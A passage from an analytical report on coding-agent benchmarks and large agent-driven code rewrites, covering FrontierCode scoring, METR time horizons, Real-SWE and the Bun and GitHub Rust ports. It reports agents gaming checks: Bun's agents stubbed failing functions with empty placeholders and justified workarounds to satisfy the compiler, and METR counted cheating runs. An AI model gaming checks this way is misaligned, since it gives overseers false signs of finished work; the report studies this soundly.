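Cognition contrasts its tasks with one from Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which the agent must write a faster replacement for part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The prompt lists the features to leave out, specifies how to handle values that Python treats as equal, and requires the new code to be at least 5,000 times as fast. The task takes a great deal of skill, but the agent doesn't have to guess what the user wants. Cognition also wants to test how well agents infer users' intentions, because in its experience with its own agent, Devin, people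 have to step in when a model misreads those intentions or overlooks an unwritten constraint.

The most relevant new criteria here are those Cognition calls thoroughness. They cover correct behaviour that the request doesn't mention but that an agent should be able to infer from the request and the existing code. For example, a user may report a bug in one part of the program that also exists in a sibling path, a second piece of code that does a similar job. An agent that fixes only the reported part has done what the prompt says, but the bug remains in the sibling path.

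The human developer in the astropy task was thorough, because the fix covered the word "NO" as well as the lowercase commands the user had complained about. Anyone who understood the cause of the reported bug could have found the other one.

These hidden requirements closely resemble the fault that OpenAI found in the sympy task about nthroot_mod, where the tests covered problems the user had never reported. Cognition defends them by arguing that a good developer can work out the missing condition. That is plausible when the same mistake appears twice, because a search of the code will find it, but less so when the second problem is nearby in the code and has a different cause. In FrontierCode, the maintainer who wrote a criterion decides which of these cases it belongs to.

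Thoroughness also conflicts with the limits on scope. The agent must correct the sibling path without being asked, but it must not tidy the function next to it. The instruction to stay within the task helped Claude Opus 5 on version 1.1, but it could hurt on version 2.0, because an agent that took it too literally might leave the second bug in place. Experienced developers routinely distinguish necessary fixes from out-of-scope cleanup, but that distinction is hard to put into a prompt.

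Scores fell far more for some models than for others when the version changed. The last column of the table estimates how far they would fall from the 43% increase in the number of blocking criteria alone. If an agent meets each criterion with the same probability, independently of the rest, the increase turns a pass rate of p into p^1.43. The estimates apply this formula to the version 1.1 scores, as a stand-in for pass rates.

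| Model | Version 1.1 Main | Version 2.0 | Expected from more blocking criteria alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 42% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 41% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 37% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 35% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 34% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 31% |

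The two leading models did slightly better than the calculation predicts, and the other six did clearly worse. All eight were within 11 points of each other on version 1.1, but the range widened to 28 points on version 2.0.

Cognition interprets this wider spread as a sign that the new version separates strong models from weaker ones. The six may be worse at inferring what a request leaves out or at making larger changes. They may also have been closer to the leaders on version 1.1 because their makers trained them on similar tasks. Cognition changed the size of the tasks and the standards at the same time, so we can't tell from the totals which explanation is right.

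### Whether to trust the benchmark

Cognition sells Devin and trains its own coding models, so it competes with most of the companies it ranks. Its results don't show obvious favouritism. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reported that SWE-2 scored 50.0% on version 1.1, level with Claude Fable 5.1. Seven weeks later, the company published a harder version, on which SWE-2 scored 23.9% and came sixth out of eight.

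Outsiders can also use SWE-2 to check whether Cognition trained its model to suit its own test. SWE-2, which Cognition made by training Kimi K3 further, beats Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on version 1.1 of the test and 6.2 on version 2.0. If the further training had mainly taught the model to satisfy version 1.1's rubrics, most of the improvement should have disappeared on version 2.0. Cognition reports mixed results on outside tests. SWE-2 scores 73.0% on Datacurve's DeepSWE, ahead of Fable 5.1 and about a point behind GPT-6 Astra. On Terminal-Bench 4 it scores 27.3%, about half the score of either of those models. But Kimi K3 was already far behind on that test, and the further training added 5.8 points, the same as on version 1.1.

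Cognition still has a subtler conflict of interest, because it decides what counts as good work. It markets its agent, Devin, as able to work alone from a brief request, and version 2.0 rewards agents for doing that. A company whose customers correct the agent as it works might have built a test of how well a model responds to correction.

The tasks are private, so outsiders can't easily check the quality of the grading. OpenAI's reviewers found faults in about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro because they could read its prompts, tests and reference patches. The benchmark's maker later repaired or removed almost two-thirds of the public tasks. Cognition's review process sounds more careful than most benchmarks', but the evidence that it works comes from Cognition.

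In return, secrecy keeps the rubrics and reference patches out of training data. The projects themselves are public, so a model may still have seen the original change. Remembering that change would help less than on SWE-bench, because Cognition says its reference solutions differ from the projects' own in 80% of version 2.0's tasks, up from 60% in the first version. Some of those differences correct mistakes by the original developers. In one case, an automated check found a security hole in a project's own code, and Cognition reported it to the maintainer.

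Cognition also lets other companies run the evaluation, and Artificial Analysis publishes its own results. These runs can confirm that a score is reproducible, but only an outside team with permission to read the criteria could establish that they are fair.

Code quality is partly a matter of taste. In METR's study, maintainers wanted changes to almost a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged. A different maintainer of jsonschema might have accepted the logging patch with a comment. METR adjusts its scores for such disagreement, but Cognition doesn't, so FrontierCode's scores reflect one group's preferences. A competent human contributor would probably score well below 100% too, so Fable 5.2's score of 49.1% doesn't mean that it is half as good as a person.

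The rubric limits the influence of taste in some ways. Style problems are usually non-blocking, so they lower a score without reducing it to zero, and the agent receives the project's written guidelines. METR's results also suggest that taste is not the main reason for the gap between tests and reviews. The maintainers were just as inconsistent when reviewing human patches, and the agents' patches still did much worse after the adjustment for this.

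The scores may matter less if agents could fix most patches after a reviewer's comment. A reviewer could point out the logging mistake in one sentence. Agents in *FeatureArc* usually repaired their earlier errors once they noticed them, so they could probably act on a reviewer's complaint. FrontierCode gives a zero both to a useless patch and to one that could be merged after a single review comment.

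Cognition answers that people increasingly want agents to work without repeated corrections. Commenting on a patch also takes time, and the reviewer has to find the problem first. A broken naming rule is quick to spot, but it takes much longer to notice that a patch which looks finished and passes its tests has left the same bug in a second file. This may be why the thoroughness criteria are the most useful part of the new version.

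Neither METR nor Cognition has measured how much of this work a round of comments would save. METR proposes comparing how long agents and people take to produce a finished patch. If agents needed only one round of brief comments, the gap in METR's study would mean a little extra work for most projects. If maintainers had to diagnose each fault themselves, they might be better off writing the patch.

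## Changes that cross several layers of a system

Suppose a company that sells software subscriptions decides to charge registered charities 20% less. The rule is simple, but a programmer has to change four parts of the system to carry it out. The database needs a new field that records which customers are charities. The server code, which calculates prices, has to apply the discount. The user interface, meaning the pages that customers and staff see, needs a box for entering a customer's status and has to show the lower price. The background job that runs every night to renew subscriptions and charge customers' cards has to use the discounted price.

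Programmers call these parts layers, and a multi-layer task is a change that must be consistent across several of them. Each layer can look correct on its own even though the change fails. For example, if the nightly job contains an old copy of the price calculation, a charity will see $80 on the website but pay $100.

### What tests of single issues leave out

SWE-bench's tests run inside one copy of one project. In the charity example, such a test would confirm that the server calculates $80, but it would never run the nightly job, so it couldn't reveal the overcharge.

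Live systems also hold data that the change must preserve. The new field is empty at first for every existing customer, so the programmer has to write a migration, a script that converts stored data to the new form. It must mark the right customers as charities without altering invoices that the company has already sent. The projects in SWE-bench are mostly libraries and tools for other programmers, with no customer records to convert.

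The layers often run as separate programs, and programmers rarely replace them all at once. For a few minutes, the old server may be working with the new database. The server will probably ignore an extra field, but it may crash if the agent has renamed a field that it still uses. A test that starts one program with an empty database can't reproduce this situation.

Some of the rules may be unwritten. Charities that pay a year in advance might already get 10% off, and the request doesn't specify whether they get both discounts. A long-serving employee may know the answer, but an agent has to look for it in the code or the company's documents, and may have to guess.

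### Multiplying the chances

The simplest prediction is that layers behave like the separate parts of a large feature. If an agent has probability p of getting each of k layers right, its chance of completing the whole change is again p^k. An agent that is right 90% of the time on each of four layers would complete the change about 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

Agents can also notice and repair their mistakes. If an agent repairs a share r of its mistakes, its chance of getting each layer right rises from p to p + r(1 − p). Repairing half of them would raise a 90% chance per layer to 95%, and the chance of getting all four layers right from 66% (0.9⁴) to 81% (0.95⁴).

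*FeatureArc* suggests a much lower r. Its agents noticed an earlier failure only about 5% of the time and repaired about two-thirds of the errors they noticed. That puts r at roughly 3.5%, which would raise the four-layer result by only one point. This estimate covers only errors that survived the agent's own checks, since the original 90% success rate per layer already accounts for mistakes the agent catches while still working on that layer.

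The formula also assumes that layers fail independently. An agent that reads "20% less" as "$20 less" will probably repeat the mistake in several layers, so they will fail together. The agent would succeed 90% of the time if the failures always coincided and 60% of the time if no two ever did. The formula's result, 66%, is close to the bottom of that range.

The chance of success can fall below 60%, because four layers that are each correct may still be incompatible. For example, the server might store prices in cents while the nightly job reads them as dollars. Four layers form six pairs, though some pairs never exchange data. If all six had to be compatible, and each was 98% of the time, the chance of success would fall to 0.9⁴ × 0.98⁶ = 58%.

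*FeatureArc* allows a rough check of the formula, with stages in place of layers. Agents passed 62.7% of first stages, so the formula predicts that they would complete 39% of the two-stage features and at most 10% of those with five or more stages. They completed 44.4% and 1.5%. The prediction is close for two-stage features but far too high for those with five or more, perhaps because each stage is harder in features with more stages.

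### METR's time horizon and Ord's half-life

Layers are hard to count because one programmer might treat the server code as a single layer and another might divide it into five. METR instead measures a task's size by how long a human expert takes to complete it. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a human expert would.

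To estimate a horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It normally runs each agent six times on every task, then fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the time humans took. In May 2026 the longest horizon was about 17 hours, for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

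In November, METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing the news site The Information, that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The time horizon, or the length of task that models can finish, has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

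The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a way to turn a horizon into a prediction for tasks of other lengths, in an essay for the research organisation Forethought, *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He treated a long task as a chain of small steps, any of which can ruin the result, with the same risk of failure in every minute of human work. Success then declines like the radioactivity of a decaying substance, and the time horizon is the half-life:

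**chance of success = 0.5^(task length / time horizon)**

If a working week is 40 hours, an agent with a one-week horizon would complete a two-day, 16-hour change 76% of the time and an 80-hour change 25% of the time. This uses the layer formula with hours in place of layers, so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. A layer that takes six hours has a 90% chance of success, and four of them together have a 66% chance, as before.

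The formula implies that an agent succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks about a third as long as its horizon, and 99% of the time only on tasks one-seventieth as long. An agent with a 40-hour horizon would therefore reach 99% reliability only on tasks that take a human about 35 minutes.

### Where the half-life breaks down

METR's estimates contradict the first of those ratios. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both the 50% and the 80% horizons for six models released between November 2025 and April 2026. Their 80% horizons are between 10% and 23% as long as their 50% horizons, not the predicted 32%. For Claude Opus 4.6, which has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, METR estimates an 80% horizon of 70 minutes, while the ratio predicts nearly four hours. The margins of error are wide and both horizons come from the same fitted curve, but all six models fall below the predicted ratio.

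Ord dropped the constant failure rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Another researcher had fitted METR's data with a formula that lets the failure rate change during a task:

**chance of success = 0.5^((task length / time horizon)^c)**

When c is 1, this is the original half-life model. Every AI model had a c significantly below 1, usually near 0.6, so its risk of failure falls as the task goes on. At 0.6, the 80% horizon should be 15% as long as the 50% horizon, well within the range that Metavert lists. People had a c of about 0.37, so a person with the same horizon as an agent would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

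*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers a different explanation that fits about as well. It treats a task's length as a difficulty rating, like a chess player's rating, and each attempt as a match that the agent wins by succeeding at the task. In the simplest form, the chance of success is the agent's horizon divided by the sum of the horizon and the task length. The table compares the three formulas for an agent with a 40-hour horizon.

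| Human time for the task | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate (c = 0.6) | Difficulty rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 93% | 84% | 91% |
| 20 hours | 71% | 63% | 67% |
| 40 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80 hours | 25% | 35% | 33% |
| 160 hours | 6% | 20% | 20% |

If long tasks fail because errors build up from step to step, checking each layer of a multi-layer change before starting the next should help a great deal. But if they fail because they are more likely to contain something the agent can't do, splitting up the change won't make that part easier.

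Repeated runs support the second explanation for many tasks. METR tested GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them and failed every time on another third. If each run had an independent risk of failure, as in the half-life model, six runs would all end the same way on at most about 7% of these tasks. The actual share was about two-thirds, so the outcome depended more on the task than on luck.

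A mixture of tasks like this could also produce the falling failure rate that persuaded Ord. As tasks get longer, an agent keeps passing the ones that suit it, so its average success rate declines more slowly than it would if every step carried the same risk of failure. Ord pointed out in his first essay that a mixture of people with different abilities would have the same effect on the human results.

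Success on the remaining third of the tasks depends partly on luck. Scale AI's *SWE Atlas is Complete*, which describes a set of benchmarks for work in real repositories, reports that models are two to three times as likely to pass a task at least once in three attempts as to pass it all three times. A company can't rely on such an agent without checking each result.

Human time is an imperfect measure of how hard a task is for an agent. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty for the agents hardly changed as human time rose from two minutes to 30, although the half-life formula implies a large drop in success rate over that range for an agent with a short horizon. For longer tasks, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of human time. Human time should therefore be a better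 guide to how hard an agent will find a two-day billing change than a small bug fix.

The horizon is also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by ErnestScribbler, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every treatment of uncertainty in the human times it tested. But a systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that applies to the new estimate, the 40-hour horizon could be as low as 17 hours or as high as 92, and the predicted success rate on a 16-hour change could be anywhere from 53% to 89%.

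Cheating adds to the uncertainty. According to Metavert, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at about 11 hours when it counted runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours when it excluded them, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust.

METR's original tasks are self-contained, have clear instructions and can be scored automatically. Changes to a company's billing system usually lack some of these features, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. The November update tested some work that requires judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in one exercise models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Designing evaluations is very different from programming, but programming can also require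 judgements that no automatic check can settle, such as what an ambiguous discount rule should mean.

### Real-SWE: ten tasks from private companies

The most direct evidence on changes that cross several layers comes from Real-SWE, which Specific Labs released in September 2026. *Introducing Real-SWE* (Specific Labs, 2026) describes ten tasks from private production code that the company licensed from businesses, including a consumer finance service and an events app with over 200,000 users. Eight models each attempted every task eight times, usually in a harness from the model's own developer.

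Besides code, an agent may have to work with databases, an imitation of Amazon's cloud services, or tools such as Slack, email and Google Drive, depending on the task. Specific Labs requires every behaviour the tests check to be stated in the request or reasonably discoverable from the code and tools.

In the task the paper prints in full, a service sends every invoice without tax. Some businesses on the platform set their own tax rate, some need a rate from an outside tax authority based on the buyer's address, and some collect no tax. Exempt customers pay no tax, whatever the business has chosen. The agent has to contact either the authority's test system or its real one, depending on the account. If the authority rejects an address, the service must report the problem and still issue the invoice.

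The invoice also has to record the rate, the tax and the total. Once the customer has paid, the service must file the sale with the authority under the same invoice number. Invoices between European businesses need both parties' VAT registrations. A correct patch therefore has to keep an invoicing service, two versions of an outside system and a ledger consistent.

That makes about nine separate requirements. If an agent had an independent 90% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all nine 39% of the time. An agent can therefore be good at every part of a task and still usually fail the task. The best agent, Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, passed 38.8% of its runs across the ten tasks. The similarity between the two figures is a coincidence, because the other nine tasks may have more or fewer requirements.

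GPT-6 Astra came second with 33.8%. With a 40-hour horizon, the half-life formula gives that success rate for tasks that take a person about 63 hours. The tax task looks shorter than that, at least for someone who knows the system. If the other tasks are also shorter, METR's horizon is too long for this kind of work, as METR's findings about messy tasks would suggest.

Ten tasks are too few for a precise estimate. Fable 5.1's score represents 31 successes in 80 runs. The margin of error would be about 11 points if the runs were independent, but about 30 points if every run of a given task had the same result. The tests are also private, so outsiders can't check them for faults.

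### Small changes to a Rails application

Results are very different for small changes to a web application. Ruby on Rails is a framework for building web applications, and a typical Rails application contains the database structure, the server code and the pages that users see. The Rails project's *Agents on Rails* tests 17 models on 21 tasks from the Writebook application, with three attempts at each task.

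*Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 each passed 58 of 63 runs, or 92%. Fable 5.1 took a median of 5.4 minutes per run, and its 63 runs cost $75 in total.

Three of its five failures were on one task, which it failed on every attempt. It passed 58 of the other 60 runs. If each run had carried the same independent risk of failure, the chance of it failing at least one task all three times would have been about 1%. Opus 5 also failed that task. As with GPT-5 in METR's tests, the outcome depended more on the task than on chance.

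These results are only weak evidence about multi-layer work, even though a Rails application has several layers. Kryukov and Petrov describe the tasks as atomic, meaning small and separate, and are preparing larger, more realistic ones because top scores on the current set are nearing the maximum.

An agent can also pass the tests without building the change as a Rails developer would. Each task has an ideal solution that uses a particular Rails feature, and Fable 5.1 identified that feature without prompting in 26 of 63 runs. In eight runs it wrote its own replacement for the feature. A replacement can pass the tests, but it leaves the project with more code to maintain.

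### Research code, long tasks and cloned products

*FrontierCS 2* tests harder programming, usually within a narrower part of a system. For almost all of its 48 tasks, Mang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) took code that researchers had released with a paper and deleted the part that contained the paper's main contribution. The agent has five hours to write a replacement that beats the original, and it may edit only certain files. The tasks cover fields from databases to robotics.

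A run passes only if the patch beats the original on every measure and every test workload, within the limits the researchers set. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 28 tasks, or 58%. Each of the other 11 agents passed fewer than half, and all 12 agents failed the same 16 tasks. Mang and colleagues ran each agent only once per task, but bad luck can't easily explain those 16. Even if each of the other 11 agents had only a one-in-ten chance of passing each task, luck would have left only about six tasks unsolved.

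Most runs that scored higher than the original overall still failed because they fell short on at least one measure or workload. In one task, the agent must speed up a video-generation program without reducing image quality. GPT-6 Astra's version was faster on every clip and, on average, more accurate than the researchers' own code, but it failed because image quality was too low in two clips. Similarly, a billing change can fail if it handles almost every customer correctly but overcharges a few.

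FrontierSWE tests agents' endurance on long technical problems, which may not cross layers at all. Its second version, from September 2026, allows up to 20 hours for each of its 34 tasks, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*. The tasks include rewriting the version-control program git in the language Zig and training a model to forecast the weather. Each agent attempts every task five times, and each attempt is scored from 0 to 100%. The headline score is the average, so 50% could mean that an agent finished half the tasks or got halfway through all of them. The score therefore can't be compared directly with a resolve rate.

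SWE Marathon comes closer to testing a complete product. ZenML, a software company that keeps a database of AI projects, describes a task in which the agent builds a clone of the workplace chat program Slack. A second AI agent grades the clone by opening it in a browser, logging in, creating channels, posting messages and adding emoji reactions, then checking the results against a rubric. This can reveal a broken button even when the server behind it works correctly.

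A clone is still easier than the charity discount in one respect. A new product has no customers, so the agent doesn't have to convert old records, keep the previous version running during the change or find out how an existing price rule works. Testing these skills would require an existing application with realistic data and a grader that changes one layer and then checks the others.

### Why the scores are so far apart

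Five models appear in both the Rails tests and Real-SWE, which makes it easier to separate the agents from the tasks.

| Model | Agents on Rails | Real-SWE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 38.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 90% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84% | 16.2% |
| Grok 4.6 | 83% | 23.8% |
| GLM 5.3 | 79% | 28.8% |

Every model loses between 50 and 71 points, so differences in ability between models can't explain the gap. The harnesses probably don't explain it either, because Real-SWE, where the scores are lower, mostly used the model makers' own harnesses.

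Unfamiliar code probably explains a small part of the gap. Models train on public repositories and can't have trained on private ones in the same way. But when Chen and colleagues disguised public projects, scores fell by 6 to 14 points, far less than the gap.

How researchers choose tasks may matter more. A benchmark that every model passes is of little use, so its builder has a reason to prefer tasks that agents fail. The Rails tests started with small tasks and are now too easy for the leading models. Specific Labs explains how it picked the companies, but with only ten tasks, a few unusually difficult ones would lower every score.

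The remaining differences are that the tax task has many requirements that must all be met at once, and that some of the information is outside the file that needs changing. Either feature would lower the score, because success fell sharply as tasks got larger in *SWE-Nexus*, and misunderstood requirements were a leading cause of failure in SWE-RPG.

Technical difficulty seems to be a poorer predictor. Few programmers could improve on published research code in five hours, yet Opus 5.5 did so on more than half of FrontierCS 2. No agent passed 40% of its runs on Real-SWE, but the comparison is loose because Opus 5.5 wasn't tested there. The benchmarks also differ in the feedback they give agents, which may explain the result. In FrontierCS 2, an agent can submit a patch at any time and receive a score on a development set, along with the number of workloads that meet each target, so it learns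 of problems while it can still fix them.

Evidence from other benchmarks also suggests that feedback is the best predictor of success. GPT-5.1-Codex solved about three times as many FeatureBench Lite tasks when it could see the tests, although the tests also supplied missing details. In *FeatureArc*, agents repaired most of the few errors they noticed. The cleanest test would give agents the same multi-layer change with and without a way to check the whole system, but no published experiment has done this.

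For the charity discount, one such check would expose the overcharge by creating a charity customer, running the nightly job and comparing the amount charged with the price on the website. An agent could write that test in a few minutes, but only if it had discovered that the nightly job calculates prices separately.

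## Large rewrites and everyday use

The best agents fail more than 60% of their runs on Real-SWE and score just under half marks on FrontierCode 2.0. Yet in the same year, engineers have used agents to rewrite programs of more than half a million lines in a different language. In May 2026, agents converted a program with 1,448 files, and the new version works. This would be almost impossible if errors simply built up with size. An agent that converted each file correctly 99% of the time would have a 0.99^1448 chance, or about one in two million, of converting them all without a mistake.

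### Bun: half a million lines in 11 days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in Zig, a language in which programmers decide when to release each piece of memory. Many of Bun's crashes came from memory errors, such as using memory after the program had released it. Rust's compiler rejects most code with such errors. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Sumner describes how agents converted all 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust in 11 days. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner used a pre-release version of its model Claude Fable 5.

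Sumner was the only engineer supervising the work. He spent about three hours working out with the model how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and the model turned the discussion into a written guide. Agents then tried the process on three files before starting on the rest. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two others looked for errors, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewing agents saw the code but not the reasoning of the agent that wrote it. At the peak, 64 agents ran at once.

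The first large-scale attempt went wrong within two minutes, when agents sharing a copy of the project began undoing each other's work with version-control commands. Later, when Sumner told the agents to make the code compile, some replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders, and others wrote long comments justifying their workarounds. He usually changed the instructions rather than fixing such code by hand. For example, he told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it.

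Bun's tests are written in TypeScript and call Bun from outside, so the same tests could check both the Zig and Rust versions. On Linux, about 60,000 tests make nearly 1.4 million separate checks. Two days after the first full run, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the Rust version once every test passed on all six platforms and he had confirmed that the agents had not skipped or deleted any.

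The tests still missed some faults. By July, Bun's team had fixed 19 regressions, or features that worked in the old version and broke in the new one. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In Zig, for instance, a function call inside an assertion (a line that checks an assumption) always runs. The Rust version used a kind of assertion that the compiler leaves out of the finished product, along with the function call inside it. As a result, automatic page reloading broke for some users, although it worked in the builds that developers use for debugging.

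Another regression came from a placeholder value that an agent left in the code. The placeholder cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. Evidently no test used a project that large.

Nineteen faults is few for a program of this size, though the count includes only those that people found before the full release. The new version also fixes 128 bugs in the old one. Anthropic has shipped the new version inside Claude Code since June, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the unreleased version number in his own copy. The agents' work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

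### GitHub: the same job in stages

GitHub's project was larger and slower. Agents converted its Copilot runtime, the harness behind several of the company's coding products, from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust in 14.5 weeks, and the AI cost about $120,000. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026), the engineer who led the work estimates that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

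Sumner had replaced everything at once, because an incremental rewrite needs temporary code to connect the old and new parts. Toub rewrote the code incrementally. *Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026) explains that the new code arrived in 128 pull requests, each replacing a piece of the old runtime, while the existing end-to-end tests kept running. For one part of the port, Toub divided the work among 15 agent sessions, each with its own copy of the project. The rest of the team kept adding features, and InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) notes that releases continued throughout.

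GitHub advertised the result as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, says this is true only in a narrow sense, because teammates reviewed the work and built the code that lets other programs use the new runtime. The port produced an average of about 11,000 lines per working day, too many for the reviewers to read closely, and Jovanović confirms that no human read all 800,000. GitHub was still cautious in early October, when the fastest way of running the new code, inside the same process as the program that uses it, remained optional.

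### When the old program supplies the answer

In both projects, the agents could read the old program to see what to build and run its tests to check whether they had built it. This removes two of the main difficulties in the benchmarks. Misread requests and bad plans ended nearly half the runs in SWE-RPG, but an agent converting a function can read the original. Hidden tests leave an agent unaware of its mistakes, whereas Bun's agents saw every failure and could keep trying. The calculation at the start of this section assumes that each mistake stays in the code. If agents find and repair most of them, the size of the program matters much less.

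Some ports use an even stricter check. Willison (2026) quotes a developer who used agents to port part of a JavaScript engine, the component that runs JavaScript, from C++ to Rust. He required the old and new versions to produce byte-for-byte identical output. He directed the agents with hundreds of small prompts, and they produced about 25,000 lines in two weeks with no known regressions. At Bun's error rate, a port that small would average less than one regression, so the clean result doesn't prove that the stricter check worked better.

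Decompiling video games is a different sort of test. Games are normally released only as machine code, and decompiling one means working backwards to source code that people can read and edit. Hobbyists often aim for source code that compiles into exactly the same machine code as the original, which a program can check automatically. Volunteer teams used to spend years on a single game. By October 2026, hobbyists with AI agents were working so quickly that the website decomp.dev announced it was closing, according to 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026). The site blamed AI for breaking the community side of the hobby. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) attributes the agents' success to the automatic check.

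Bun's agents could translate from readable, well-organised code. A decompiling agent has no such code and usually no tests, but it can compare every attempt with the compiled original. Agents have succeeded in both settings, which suggests that being able to check their work matters more than having readable source code to copy.

Some programs are easier to check completely than others. *Brownfield Agentic Engineering* (Osmani, 2026) describes older systems that can no longer be fully understood from their code, because other teams and older services depend on behavior that nobody has documented. Downie had a small version of this problem when he moved his blogging software to a new framework by hand. The new version had to accept users' existing passwords and keep old web addresses working. A test that starts with an empty database would miss failures in either.

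Engineers can build part of the missing check by running the old and new versions side by side. *Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents* (Turner, 2026) describes an add-on for Claude Code that gives both versions the same inputs and compares the results, allowing for rounding. It also deliberately inserts faults into the code to check whether the tests detect them. These faults can reveal weak tests, but the comparison covers only behaviour that somebody thinks to trigger.

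A Microsoft job advertisement set a target of one engineer converting a million lines of code in a month. *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* calls this idea dangerously naive for the old systems of banks and governments. Bun was ported at about 1.5 million lines a month, so the pace is possible, but the engineer had created Bun himself and its tests were unusually thorough. The objection still applies to a payroll system that has few tests and whose programmers have retired.

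### What checkability leaves unexplained

Bun's agents replaced broken functions with placeholders even though the project had good tests. The placeholders satisfied the compiler, which was the only check the agents had been told to pass at that stage. Sumner had to notice the problem and change the process. No published project of this size has run the same port without an expert watching, so it's unclear how much of the success was due to the tests and how much to him.

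The agents also had far more resources than they get in a benchmark. On DeepSWE, Claude Fable 5 cost about three cents for each line changed in the reference patch. Bun's port cost about 21 cents for each of its roughly 780,000 lines of Rust, more than six times as much. The extra money paid for repeated review and correction. Similar spending might prevent some failures on DeepSWE, although an agent that misreads the request would probably spend part of the money refining the wrong feature.

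Successful projects also get more publicity. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) lists recent or planned rewrites at Shopify, X and Discord as well as the two described here. It also recalls a famous warning from 2000 that rewriting a program from scratch is the worst strategic mistake a software company can make. A company that spent $150,000 on agents and abandoned the result would have little reason to write about it, whereas Anthropic and GitHub sell the tools their engineers used. The two ports show that agents can do this work under good conditions, but not how often they succeed.

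### Research tasks at OpenAI

The best recent evidence on agents' success rate outside benchmarks comes from OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October, its agents working without help completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the software that runs finished models for users.

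The 46% is far below what METR's time horizons would suggest. For an agent with a 40-hour horizon, the three formulas in the previous section give a success rate of 86% to 95% on a three-hour task, and OpenAI's researchers had access to models with roughly that horizon. However, everyday tasks are usually messier than METR's, and OpenAI counts only tasks the agent finished alone, so the 46% excludes any that needed even one short correction.

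Agents scored low on serving code even though engineers can measure its speed and check its output, which suggests that agents don't always do well when a computer can check the result. FrontierCS 2 gave agents similar measurements as they worked, and every agent still failed the same 16 of its 48 tasks. An agent can learn from a check that its code is too slow, but it must still think of a way to make the code faster. Ports seldom require agents to invent a method, because the old program already contains one that works.

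OpenAI's success charts also leave out uncertain outcomes, as The Rundown AI points out, so the true rates could be higher or lower. If OpenAI calculated the 46% this way, and one task in five was uncertain, the true rate could be anywhere from 37% to 57%.

Longer tasks depended more on people. According to The Rundown AI, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. A benchmark that forbids intervention would record less than half of those successes. It would correctly measure what the agent can do alone, but greatly underestimate what a researcher and an agent can finish together.

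### Developers' time and real pull requests

A coding agent that can finish a task doesn't necessarily save developers time. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer when they could use it, although they had expected to be 24% faster and afterwards believed they had been 20% faster. They mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now far behind the best models.

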